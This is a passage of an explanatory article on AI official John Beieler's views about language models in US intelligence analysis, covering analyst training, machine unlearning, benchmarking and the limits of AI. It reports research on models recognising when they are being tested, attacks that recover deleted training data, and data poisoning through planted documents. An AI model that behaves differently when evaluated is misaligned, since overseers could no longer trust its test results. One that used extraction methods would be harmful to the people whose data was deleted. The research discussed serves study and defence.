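# John Beieler's public views on generative AI in US intelligence analysis

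## Who is John Beieler, and where did he set out his views?

John Beieler is an American political scientist and machine-learning researcher who in 2024 became the first chief AI officer of the US intelligence community, the 18 government bodies that collect and analyse intelligence. He now directs a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. In spring 2024 he urged analysts to learn how AI models fail, and in July he told The Washington Times (2024) that the community saw advances in AI as more of an opportunity than a threat. In an Associated Press story, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024), he warned against deploying a model quickly and discovering years later what it contained or did.

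### Analysts and language models

The 18 bodies do very different work. The National Security Agency intercepts communications, for example, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency studies images of the earth. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which is about twenty years old, coordinates them. ODNI (2024) still cites the instructions of its first director, John Negroponte, who wanted no gaps between domestic and foreign intelligence and wanted spending to produce results now and build future capabilities. Beieler's jobs at ODNI concerned those future capabilities.

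An analyst's work starts with a question, such as whether one country is preparing to invade another. Agencies assign collectors to it, who gather intercepted calls, satellite pictures, informants' reports and public material. Specialists translate, transcribe and label this material so that it can be read. The analyst then picks out what is relevant, compares conflicting accounts, judges what is probably true, and drafts a report for policymakers. Leidos' *National Security AI Leaders Discuss Guiding Principles, Commitment to Ethical AI* (2024) gives the official names for the stages: tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination.

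Intelligence analysis differs from other research because some of the evidence is meant to mislead. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer whom Bajak quotes, compared the job to a jigsaw puzzle in which somebody keeps stealing your pieces and slipping in pieces from a different puzzle.

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of a passage, compares its prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts its internal numbers, repeating this many billions of times. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, so that it can answer questions, summarise documents or draft a memo. Large language models are one kind of generative AI, the class of systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request.

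Because the model predicts plausible text, it can present a false statement as fact, an error researchers call a hallucination. What it has learned is spread across its internal numbers, so no one can look up a single entry and erase it. Beieler spoke about both problems. Both were practical concerns for the agencies by then. Bajak reported in May 2024 that thousands of analysts were using Osiris, a CIA system that summarises unclassified material and answers follow-up questions about it.

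### From political science to AI research

Beieler earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Louisiana State University and a master's and doctorate from Pennsylvania State University. He told The Washington Times (2024) that an interest in statistics and econometrics led him to apply machine learning to protests, civil unrest, coups and leadership changes. He said his early work helped him forecast violence in Afghanistan down to the province level.

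Forecasts of this kind use event data, the large records political scientists keep of who did what to whom, which software extracts from news stories. In *Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data*, a paper he wrote at Johns Hopkins University, Beieler (2016) explained that the standard programs looked up words in dictionaries of actors and actions that people had compiled by hand over two decades. A program recorded no event if a phrase was missing from the dictionary, and the wrong event if it picked out the wrong phrase. The available datasets also drew only on English text.

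He tried neural networks instead. The task was to sort each sentence into one of four classes, according to whether it described conflict or cooperation and whether that took the form of words or deeds. A network that read the text character by character chose the right class for 94% of English sentences and 93% of Arabic ones. A network that read whole words managed 85% in English and did far worse in Arabic. (The table of results gives 25%, though the text describes a gap of only "over 20%".)

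Beieler had no large set of sentences labelled by people, so he used labels from one of the dictionary programs, and for Arabic he copied them from the matching English sentences. The 94% therefore measures how often the network agreed with the older software, including its errors. He also acknowledged in the paper that the networks could not yet identify the actors. The work is still useful background for his later remarks because, eight years before he was advising spy agencies on chatbots, he was working on software that reads more news than people can and passes the result to a human forecaster.

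In 2017 he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), an ODNI organisation that funds research for the intelligence community. There he managed work on language technology and on the weaknesses of AI systems. According to the University of Maryland's *John Beieler*, he created two programmes, BETTER and SAILS.

BETTER (Better Extraction from Text Towards Enhanced Retrieval) was meant to help analysts find relevant documents in large volumes of text. At a March 2018 briefing for would-be contractors, quoted at length in The Sociable's *Intel agency awards contract to company that harvests social media text, data* (2019), Beieler said that more text arrived each day, in more languages, than any team could get through. He compared an analyst who searches for what is already familiar to someone looking for lost keys under the streetlight. He proposed a recommender system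 that would extract people, organisations and events from documents, learn from the analyst's reactions and move the most relevant documents to the top of the list.

IARPA's *BETTER* describes a demanding test in which systems had to handle foreign languages for which they had received no training examples. The programme ran from October 2019 to March 2023. Beieler had moved on by the time it started, and ODNI's *IARPA Launches “BETTER” Program to Improve Information Extraction for Analysts* (2019) names Carl Rubino as the programme's manager. The Maryland laboratory that Beieler now runs was one of the organisations that tested the systems.

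SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) was an IARPA programme to prevent trained models from revealing their training data. Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019) describes the two attacks it was meant to defeat. In a model inversion attack, someone works backwards from a model's outputs to reconstruct its training data, such as a face. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to learn only whether a particular example was in the training set, which is damaging if the set is a list of suspects. IARPA wanted defences that would work whether attackers knew everything about the model or almost nothing. It planned four six-month rounds of competition, covering text, faces and voices.

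The SAILS programme is directly relevant to what Beieler said in 2024 about personal data in language models. By then he had been familiar for years with the idea that a model retains traces of the people in its training data. SAILS tried to stop a model from leaking those traces. Making a model forget them is a different problem, and Beieler later said nobody could guarantee that it would.

ODNI chose him as its director of science and technology in June 2019 and promoted him to assistant director of national intelligence in June 2023. An ODNI spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk (2024) that he was also the intelligence community's first chief AI officer, a post he held in addition to these duties. A week earlier, the White House budget office had told all federal agencies to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days.

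He did not hold the post for long. On 27 June 2024 the University of Maryland announced that he would become executive director of its Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS). ARLIS is one of 15 university-affiliated research centres that the Pentagon sponsors, and the only one devoted to intelligence and national security. The university's *John Beieler Named Executive Director of UMD’s Applied Research Laboratory* (2024) gives his starting date as 23 September 2024, while Maryland Today's *Executive Director Named for Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security* gives 1 September. On either date, he was still in government when he gave two of his longest interviews that July and August, after his departure had become public.

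### AIM and the Chief AI Officer Council

As chief AI officer, Beieler chaired the Chief AI Officer Council, which brought together the AI chiefs of the 18 intelligence bodies. The council's origins go back to July 2018, when the director of national intelligence and the principal deputy director, Sue Gordon, sent staff a memo, ODNI's *IC2025 Vision and Foundational Priorities* (2018). The memo put "Augmenting Intelligence Using Machines", or AIM, first among the priorities for all the agencies. Gordon became AIM's public advocate.

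The full strategy, *The AIM Initiative*, followed in January 2019. It argued for using machines because data was growing much faster than the workforce. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had estimated that, at the current rate of collection, the agency would need more than 8 million imagery analysts by 2037. The strategy called for the agencies to adopt the best commercial AI quickly, share data and models, and stop competing with each other for the same few experts.

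It is also quite cautious for a document of its kind. It warns that a tiny change to a picture can fool an image classifier, and that a classifier trained on photographs taken on the ground may fail on pictures taken from above. It tells the agencies to plan for "failure modes" and to be ready for the slow work that remains once "the media hype dies down". Language models of the present sort barely existed at the time, but much of what Beieler said about them in 2024 is consistent with this document. That April, ClearanceJobs (2024) reported his advice to analysts, which centred on failure modes.

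It is not entirely clear how AIM led to the council. According to ClearanceJobs, Beieler presented AIM in his speech as the starting point and the council as the governing body added later. He told The Washington Times that the group drafting the community's AI rules had grown out of a gathering of machine-learning specialists in the agencies more than five years earlier. The dates match, so most likely an informal network formed around the time of AIM and later acquired a formal membership and a chair.

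The formal council was new when he first spoke about it. On 4 April 2024 he said that it had been meeting every two weeks for the previous two months, and Federal News Network reported that it answered directly to Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence. Insiders pronounced its initials "chow". It had two main jobs that spring, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI’s John Beieler Assumes Chief AI Officer Role*: to write the first directive on AI for the whole community and to update ODNI's AI strategy. The directive came out after he had left, as ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and made the council a formal requirement. (A similarly named council covers the whole federal government. The CAIO Council's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council* lists ODNI among its members, with the Federal Chief Information Officer in the chair.)

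### The public statements of 2024

Beieler's known statements on language models and their use in intelligence come from six occasions, all in 2024:

- 4 April: the keynote speech at a symposium of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an association for the intelligence field, in Arlington, Virginia. Federal News Network covered it as news. ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, published the fullest account, most of it paraphrase.
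- 8 May: remarks at an AI expo in Washington held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank on technology and national security. The Washington Times (2024) reported them the next day and added a comment that he made to the paper afterwards.
- 23 May: the Associated Press story by Bajak. It draws on an interview with Beieler but has many other speakers, and quotes him only twice.
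- 25 July: an interview with The Washington Times on general intelligence, hallucinations and the difficulty of measuring what models can do.
- 1 August: a second interview in the same paper, chiefly about the coming directive and competition with China.
- 5 August: a summary by the contractor Leidos of a public conversation at a conference of ACT-IAC, a forum for government and the technology industry. It does not say when the conversation took place.

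The Leidos summary is the weakest evidence of these. Beieler shared the stage with William Streilein, chief technology officer of the Pentagon's AI office, and the summary combines their points without attributing them to either speaker. Both officials were content to have it published under their names, but a sentence from it can be treated as Beieler's own view only if he said something similar elsewhere.

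The record is thin. His quoted words from all six occasions total well under a thousand, and many concern the directive or the race with China. Reporters chose the quotations, and the INSA speech is recorded mainly in paraphrase. None of the six occasions dates from his time at ARLIS. The Potomac Officers Club, which holds events for government contractors, has a speaker profile, *John Beieler*, that gives his Maryland title but none of his remarks.

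He was also a serving official on all of these occasions. He often said "we" and was plainly giving the position of his office, which was then negotiating the new rules with the White House, Congress and the agencies. According to Bajak, most of the agencies' experiments with generative AI were secret. Beieler may well have known of successes or failures he could not mention, so his silence about a particular use is poor evidence of what he thought of it.

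## What did he want language models to do, and what was left to analysts?

Beieler said very little in public about what specific tasks language models should do. His keynote at the INSA symposium in April 2024 covered AI's role in daily analysis in the coming years, but INSA's recap, *Spring Symposium* (2024), gives no details. The most specific list of uses comes from the Leidos summary of his ACT-IAC conversation with William Streilein, but either speaker may have supplied it.

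According to that account, language models were useful for back-office tasks and for updating legacy code (old software that an organisation still depends on), where mistakes do little harm. Before moving on to riskier uses, people would need a "maturity model" showing what protection each use required. Streilein's office was writing one, a five-level rubric for teams of humans and machines. The discussion also touched on a much more ambitious effort by the intelligence community to rethink the analyst's whole workflow in light of what algorithms could now do.

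Updating old code is a sensible place to start because a programmer can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results. But "low consequence" is a loose category, since some old code sorts the payroll and some presumably routes intercepted messages, where a small error could matter a great deal.

A workshop that same summer gives some idea of what a redesigned workflow might look like. The Next Wave (2025), a technology journal published by the National Security Agency (NSA), describes how more than 40 specialists worked on collecting, summarising and combining information, aiming to automate a "daily report" for each analyst. Beieler's 2018 pitch for the BETTER programme had a similar aim, though it predated today's chatbots.

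### Analysts who know how their tools fail

He was clearer about the role of analysts. In the INSA keynote, as ClearanceJobs paraphrased it, he said that analysts should understand the tools they use. He said it is easy to write the technology off, but more important to know its failure modes, the particular ways in which it goes wrong. This requires more than general caution. For example, an analyst who knows that a translation program often mistranslates slang can rely on it for a government decree and call in a linguist for an intercepted phone call, while one who merely distrusts the program will either ignore it or check everything.

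Beieler thought agencies needed to retrain their staff, which would fill many of the current gaps because existing staff already know the work. He thought they also needed to recruit people with technical degrees, who are so scarce in national security that agencies often poach them from one another.

He also encouraged people with degrees in social science and the liberal arts to apply. "We are a human organization," he said, and it needed to bring people and technology together. This partly described his own career. He made a similar point about the community's AI rules that August, when he told The Washington Times (2024) that AI was a "team sport" for lawyers, buyers, policy staff and data scientists. He did not explain in either case what a social scientist would do differently when using a language model.

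At least one agency has since built a good deal of the training. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) now has beginner, middle and top tiers of AI instruction, Major General Robert Kinney told a panel covered by AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. Kinney expects analysts to build their own AI agents one day. (An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using other software as it goes.)

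### An illustration: a summary of 200 reports

In an invented example, not one of Beieler's, an analyst has 200 reports bearing on whether a country is about to invade its neighbour and asks a language model for a two-page summary.

The model can do much of this work. It can translate the foreign-language reports, set aside near-duplicates, sort the rest by place and date, pull out every mention of troop movements and flag conflicting statements. Then it can draft the two pages, with a report number beside each claim. Such systems often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which search software first fetches relevant passages and the model writes from them, so it relies less on what it learned in training. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* rates these systems as "exceptionally good" at quick overviews of long documents. It also raises the question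 of how anyone can verify that the overviews meet the intelligence community's standards for analysis, which include objectivity and traceability to sources.

Suppose the draft makes 30 claims, each citing a different report and each with a 97% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, there is about a 60% chance (1 − 0.97³⁰) that at least one claim is wrong, so the analyst has to check the draft against all 30 reports. An informant may have said that a tank brigade could move by Friday, while the draft has it definitely moving. Or the original report may have contained only the sighting of the tanks, and the invasion was another analyst's guess. One of the standards discussed by McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst, requires writers to keep the underlying information separate from analysts' assumptions and judgments, but a fluent summary can easily mix them.

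Tracing a claim to a report is also not enough, because the report has its own source. If five reports of fuel trucks near the border all come from one informant, they are a single piece of evidence rather than strong confirmation, and the informant may be working for the other side.

It is harder to check what the model left out. The draft cites 30 reports and leaves 170 uncited. If one of the uncited reports contains the most important fact, that the brigade's soldiers have gone home on leave, checking the citations won't reveal it. An analyst who saves time by reading only 20 of the 170, chosen at random, has about a 12% chance of finding it. Searching for evidence against the draft's conclusion would work better, but the analyst has to know enough about that army to guess what such evidence would look like.

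A wrong line of test code does less harm than a wrong summary. The program usually crashes or gives an odd result within minutes, and the programmer fixes the line before anyone outside the team has relied on it. Analysts have no similarly quick way to discover that a summary is wrong. They may have to wait weeks to see whether an army invades, and by then other analysts may have quoted the summary and a president may have acted on it.

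### What the agencies did with the models

The agencies were already using generative AI for much more than back-office work when Leidos published its account in August 2024, as the wide use of Osiris shows. The CIA's Open Source Enterprise developed Osiris for work that had relied mainly on human labour until a few years earlier, according to Ewbank (2024), a former head of digital innovation at the agency. The CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, told Bajak that Osiris used several models from different commercial suppliers. He also said that analysts had to be able to mark "with absolute certainty where the information comes from", so they had to trace claims as in the example above.

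In March, The Washington Times (2024) reported on an open-source intelligence strategy from the CIA and ODNI, Beieler's own office. The strategy listed summarising large amounts of text among the opportunities for generative AI, and called for new training and working methods to deal with hallucinations.

Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of AI innovation, gave a longer list of uses in a June 2024 speech covered by Defense One's *The US intelligence community is embracing generative AI*. Raman said analysts were using generative AI on classified work to search for material, help with writing, brainstorm and come up with counterarguments. With open-source material, they also used it to classify and triage events and to ask questions in ordinary language. Raman added that users had to be able to check the output for accuracy.

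These are analysts' jobs, but mistakes in some do much more harm than in others. A poor counterargument wastes a minute, while a poor triage decision can be as damaging as the missing report in the example, because nobody may ever open the item that the software ranked last. The ACT-IAC principle of starting where errors do little harm still works here, but only if agencies apply it to each step of the analyst's day, because analysis includes both safe and dangerous tasks.

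By April 2026 the CIA wanted to go further. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and would put AI "coworkers" into analysts' software in the coming years. Within a decade, he said, officers would manage teams of AI agents. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* quotes him as saying the coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would help them draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Government Executive's article of the same title adds that humans would stay involved. Neither article gives the subject of the AI-generated report or says how much of it a person rewrote, so the report is weak evidence of what the models can do unaided.

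Ellis's list is curious because it includes both editing for clarity, which is close to back-office work, and drafting key judgments, which is very close to the thinking that Ellis reserved for people. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, the part a busy policymaker is most likely to read.

The NSA's public plans are more modest. Its cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, September 2026). A few weeks earlier, at an event covered in GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the aim was to enhance analysts and that no model could replace their creative thought. The DIA's director said at the same event that machines should take over rote tasks so that analysts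 could concentrate on analysis. Beieler had the same division of labour in mind in 2018, when machines were far less capable.

### Why Linda Weissgold thinks analysts will stay

Officials at all these agencies say that AI will not replace analysts. Linda Weissgold, who ran analysis at the CIA until 2023, has given the most developed reasons. In 2024 she told Bajak that war-gaming would be a "killer app" for generative AI, and recalled that the CIA had already used older AI to alert analysts at home when something important had happened. The alerts left out what had happened because that was classified. But she did not expect AI to replace analysts soon, and doubted that any president would accept a conclusion because "the black box just told me so".

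Weissgold repeated the argument in April 2026, when discussion had moved from chatbots to agents. In this view, intelligence begins with a question, which takes human curiosity, and ends with someone explaining the reasons for the answer. The analyst is personally responsible for that answer and is the "last line of defense", as Weissgold put it in a webinar summarised in INSA's *The Future of Data* (2026).

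The point about responsibility is the stronger of the two, because it holds even if the models do everything well. A president who sends troops based on an assessment wants to be able to question a person about it, however accurate the software has been. The point about the black box is weaker, because a model that cites its sources and sets out its argument gives the analyst something to defend, although the model may not have reached its answer that way.

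Weissgold's argument also doesn't settle how many analysts an agency needs. One person could take responsibility for work that used to occupy ten, and Ellis's officers with their teams of agents seem close to that. Not everyone wants a person at every step, either. Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025) reports that Raman said that year that the CIA understood "when it's important to have a human in the loop", which implies that sometimes it isn't.

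### Can analysts check a tool that shapes their thinking?

In June 2026 a researcher at the National Intelligence University, which educates the intelligence community's staff, warned that generative AI influences an analyst's reasoning before there is any conclusion to check, a problem that human sign-off does not solve. Earlier technology mostly changed what analysts had to work with, such as by providing more data or faster processing. Generative AI also suggests hypotheses, frames the problem and builds the narrative, so the analyst ends up choosing among its ideas. Its confident prose encourages too much trust, particularly from people short of time, and it may lead everyone to favor the most common interpretation. Junior analysts may also lose the long arguments with mentors through which they learn judgment.

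The researcher reasoned from theories of how people think together and did not test any analysts, so the size of the effect is unknown. The mechanism is plausible, though, and the example of the 200 reports illustrates how it could work. Even if all 30 claims in the draft are correct and the analyst has checked each one, the draft could still open with the tanks because most of the reports mention them. The analyst might then spend the afternoon working out when the tanks will move and never ask whether the government could pay for a war.

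Beieler's view of the analyst's role addresses part of this. The researcher recommended training analysts in the limits of AI, and Beieler had asked for much the same thing two years earlier. One could also stretch his "failure modes" to include a tendency to narrow the analyst's view. But in the speech as reported, a well-trained analyst catches the tool's mistakes. This works for a false claim but much less well for an accurate, one-sided summary, because there is no mistake to catch and the analyst has already absorbed the slant by the time they check it.

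Agencies would have to build other safeguards into the way they organise the work. The researcher wanted analysts to label what AI had contributed, record their prompts, use several models, and keep up formal dissent. More simply, analysts could write down their own view before opening the summary. An agency could measure the summary's effect by giving two groups the same 200 reports, letting only one group see the summary first, and comparing their conclusions. At the symposium where Beieler gave his keynote, Rachael Martin of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argued for testing how well whole AI-enabled workflows perform, according to INSA. Beieler's own reported remarks on measurement that year were about the models.

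## Which limits of language models did he warn about?

Beieler gave his most specific warning to Bajak in May 2024, when he said that no one who trains large language models could delete one piece of information from a model and offer "a robust empirical guarantee of that forgetting". Bajak connected the remark with data about US persons, chiefly American citizens and permanent residents, which intelligence agencies may handle only under special rules.

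### Why deletion is hard

Each passage used to train a language model slightly changes a large share of the model's internal numbers, called weights, and millions of other passages change the same weights. A clerk can delete a row from a database and check that it has gone, but a language model has no separate record of each passage to delete. If one passage contains a man's home address, the address becomes a tiny adjustment spread over billions of weights that also help the model spell street names and write letters. Reversing that adjustment later wouldn't work, because everything the model learned afterwards built on it.

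The most reliable fix is to retrain the model without the passage. Retraining a large model is very expensive and, as *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) points out, usually requires access to all the original data. An agency that bought its model from a company is unlikely to have that access.

A version that takes less computing splits the data into separate shards before training. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) also counts this as exact unlearning. With 20 shards, a developer trains 20 models, each on a twentieth of the data, and combines them. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it, which takes about a twentieth of the computing needed to retrain them all. The saving shrinks quickly when requests come in batches. Ten records scattered at random fall into about eight shards, so the developer has to redo 40% of the training.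 Each model has also learned from much less text, which is a serious handicap for language models.

Most research is therefore on approximate unlearning, which keeps the existing model and tries to undo the effect of the unwanted text. In gradient ascent, a common method, the developer runs training in reverse on that text, changing the weights so that the model becomes less likely to produce it. Many versions also train on other material to limit damage to the model. Gradient ascent can be very quick. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) reports an experiment in which it settled after about eight minutes on a single graphics card. However, a model may still contain text that it has stopped producing.

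### Can people recover the deleted data?

Khan and Sohel used a standard test in which a model has to forget 400 questions and answers about invented authors while remembering 3,600 others. They then compressed the weights to 4 bits each, as developers often do to make a model cheaper to run. Compression raised the model's accuracy on the questions it was supposed to forget from 0.8% to 15.1% with one method, and from 2.8% to 26.2% with gradient ascent. Only one method reliably withstood compression, but it left the model answering under 5% of the other questions correctly, compared with about half under the methods that failed.

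*QUAIL* (2026) explains how this can happen. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so compression rounds each weight to the nearest one. If unlearning has moved a weight by less than half the gap between values, it often rounds to the same value as it would have before unlearning.

Compression doesn't always undo unlearning, though. Khan and Sohel found this effect only when the unlearning was in a small add-on to the model, and it disappeared when they merged the add-on into the main weights before compressing them. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method that withstood compression and two other attacks.

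The more serious attacks compare copies of the model from before and after the deletion. *TRACE* (2026) starts with the part of the model that holds a separate list of numbers for each word fragment. The lists that changed during unlearning reveal which fragments the deleted text contained. The attacker then assembles these fragments into sentences, keeping those that the old copy rates as likely and the new copy rates as unlikely. In tests with Llama 2 models on two standard datasets, the attack rebuilt at least 90% of the deleted passages exactly, without prior knowledge of their contents.

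Retraining is much more effective, but it has a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues gave the first half of each deleted passage to an attacker, who tried to recover the rest. With only the retrained models, the attacker recovered at most 1.3% of the passages. On one dataset, the attacker recovered 38% using the old copy of a Llama 2 model, and 44% using the old and retrained copies together. For a smaller model, using both copies raised the figure from 10% to 22%. So retraining removes the data from the new model, but the developer also has to destroy the old one, and organisations like to keep old versions for audits or in case an update goes wrong.

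*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) examined whether a provider could also prove to someone that it had deleted their data. It tested eleven methods on four points: whether the model forgot the data, kept its other knowledge, avoided revealing what it had been made to forget, and left the provider with evidence of the deletion. None of the methods passed all four. The paper's own remedy improved the scores considerably, but it uses the original model to draft each answer and a filter to reject drafts too close to the deleted material, so an agency that used it to purge a record would still have that record inside a working model.

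Beieler's warning therefore still holds for approximate unlearning, the kind most developers can afford. He put it a little too strongly if retraining counts as deletion. A method such as *KUDA* may survive every attack its inventors try and still fail against a later one.

These experiments are also easier than real life, because the researchers know exactly which text they want to remove. *What Should LLMs Forget?* notes that unlearning methods don't identify which personal data a model has memorised. A person may appear in court records or a neighbour's blog, perhaps under a nickname, so a developer who deletes one document may leave the same facts in a dozen others.

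### What this means for data on Americans

If an agency discovers that it collected an American's emails without authority, it can purge them from its databases. But if it has already trained a model on them, it can't be sure of removing them from the model. A commercial model may already contain personal details of millions of Americans, which its developer took from the web and the agency never decided to collect.

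ODNI's January 2025 directive *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505) addresses this privacy risk mostly through rules on training data. It allows agencies to train models only on synthetic or lawfully obtained data, and orders the intelligence community's chief AI officer to write guidance on training data that may include information on US persons. The U.S. Code also requires rules on when agencies should test models against attacks on privacy, which were the subject of Beieler's old SAILS programme.

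The directive is stricter about classified data. If a model could reasonably "reveal or recreate" classified data it was exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of that data. One top-secret report in the training set could make a summary of a newspaper article top secret, unless other classification guidance allows an exception. The rule makes sense only if a model may retain anything it has been shown, which is very close to what Beieler told Bajak.

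### Measuring what a model can do

In July 2024 Beieler told The Washington Times (2024) that there was no "really good, consistent way of measuring the performance of models". He said some models were good at coding but struggled to answer questions, while others were the reverse. He wanted much more rigorous research so that agencies would know which models to deploy and which to fine-tune (train further for a particular job).

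His description of the models is only partly right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models ranked on different standard tests and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A model that is good at code is therefore usually good at answering questions too. But some of these comparisons include models released years apart, which can raise the correlation because a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test. An agency has to choose between models released within a few months of each other, and their rankings may differ much more from test to test.

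Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single general factor accounted for about half the variation in scores. A second, much weaker factor separated models good at multi-step computer tasks from those better at vision and advanced maths, with Anthropic's Claude models at one end and several OpenAI models at the other. Beieler had this sort of trade-off in mind, though it is smaller than he implied.

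A single average score can completely hide how a model's performance differs between tasks. Suppose one model scores 90 for code and 60 for translating Pashto, while another scores 75 for both. Their averages are equal, but a team of programmers should choose the first and a team that translates Afghan phone calls the second. Even the Pashto score doesn't show whether the model leaves a gap or invents something when it can't make out a word, and an analyst would much prefer the gap.

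Methods for evaluating language models are still unsettled. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", and asked for comments on draft guidance by the end of March 2026. It has also started a programme that tests models on data withheld from them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This matters because a model trained on the test questions can score highly from memory.

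In December 2025 Congress ordered the intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another officer chosen by the director, to set testing standards and benchmarks. The text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, gives machine translation and object detection and recognition as examples of common uses. It doesn't mention summarising documents or answering questions, though thousands of analysts were already using Osiris for these tasks.

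### Models that recognise a test

Beieler did not mention that models can often tell when someone is testing them, a problem that has become more pressing since. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined how well 12 models could distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, and the weakest would do so 76% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of the three big companies in the study did better than its predecessors.

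If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave in an analyst's office. Li and colleagues measured only how well models recognise tests, and the evidence on whether models behave differently when they do is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' behaviour changed little when they remarked that they were being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator who refused to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

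Intelligence agencies could test models on old classified questions from their archives whose answers they now know. No commercial developer could have trained on these questions, and a test built from real cases would also look much more like ordinary work.

### False answers and hostile uses

Beieler's recorded remarks on hallucination are brief. The Washington Times reported only that the intelligence community was paying close attention to it. ODNI was already funding research on the problem. In January 2024, The Japan Times described its efforts, including a project called Bengal, to use language models without letting them leak secrets or generate fake data.

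Hallucinations have become less common since then, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a report chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But even rare errors add up over a long document. In the earlier example of a 30-claim summary, cutting the error rate to a tenth would still leave about a 9% chance of at least one mistake, and an analyst who had just read several summaries without errors might well have stopped checking.

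He also worried about what adversaries would do with AI. He told The Washington Times that agencies were watching how adversaries explored combining it with biotechnology and agriculture, but the article gives no example. Later evidence makes the biological part of the concern look reasonable. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the Bengio report, lists 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those as fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. However, these are biology tools rather than general language models, and the figures don't show that any government has misused them.

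The evidence on hacking is more direct. According to the press release, criminals can now buy ready-made AI tools for attacks, and an AI agent finished in the top 5% of teams at a major cybersecurity competition in 2025.

Adversaries could also tamper with the agencies' own models, a danger that Bajak raises without attributing it to Beieler. For example, they might plant false documents online, hoping that a developer will train a model on them. A developer who discovered the documents later would face the same deletion problem as with a citizen's address.

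Beieler still described AI as more of an opportunity than a threat, though he called the intelligence community "a little bit paranoid by nature" and said it considered the downsides of both its own and its adversaries' use of AI.

### General intelligence and sentience

Beieler also told The Washington Times in July 2024 that no one was close to producing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. That assessment has not held up well. By the end of 2026, models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades. The definition is still debatable, since "most tasks" might include physical work such as nursing and plumbing. But analysts do much of their work on computers, and an agency that had planned around his remark would have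 been poorly prepared for the models available two years later.

His claim that general intelligence is hard to measure is better supported. Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for why models tend to improve at everything together. They may have one underlying ability that helps with every task, or developers may be paying to train them in each skill separately. If the second is right, a model could do very well on every published test and still fail at an unusual job that nobody had trained it for. Before the mathematical results of 2026, Epoch AI saw weak evidence for the second explanation in the Claude models, which were excellent at computer tasks but not exceptional at advanced maths.

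Beieler also said that AI seemed to have "blown past things like the Turing Test quietly". In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The claim was plausible given how well chatbots wrote by 2024, but he cited no experiment, and the result depends a lot on how long the judge has and what they ask. The test measures only how well a machine imitates a person in conversation, so a model could pass it and still invent a source.

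In the same sentence he mentioned "the bar for sentient AI", but sentience, the ability to feel, is separate from capability. A program might write excellent code and feel nothing. The progress since 2024 therefore counts against his remark on general intelligence but not, by itself, against his view of sentience.

He held that view tentatively. He said he hadn't given the question much thought, had seen no evidence that the field was heading towards sentience, and didn't think anyone really believed computers were sentient. Asking the models wouldn't settle the question, because they learned from many human descriptions of feelings and could produce similar ones whether or not they had feelings.

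## How fast did he think intelligence agencies should adopt language models?

Beieler gave no timetable in any of his known statements. He worked to help agencies buy new technology faster, but warned them against rushing language models into use. He told Bajak in May 2024 that he did not want agencies to "move quickly and deploy one of these things", then realise "two or three years from now" that it held information, or had some effect or "emergent behavior", that they had not anticipated. (Emergent behaviour is behaviour that appears in a model without anyone having designed it.)

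If the hidden information is an American's medical history, the agency can't reliably delete it from the model, so it has to replace the model or get permission to keep it. Unforeseen behaviour may be easier to correct but much harder to find. A model might soften its warnings whenever the earlier reports in a file sounded confident, and analysts could use it for years without noticing.

### Buying quickly and deploying carefully

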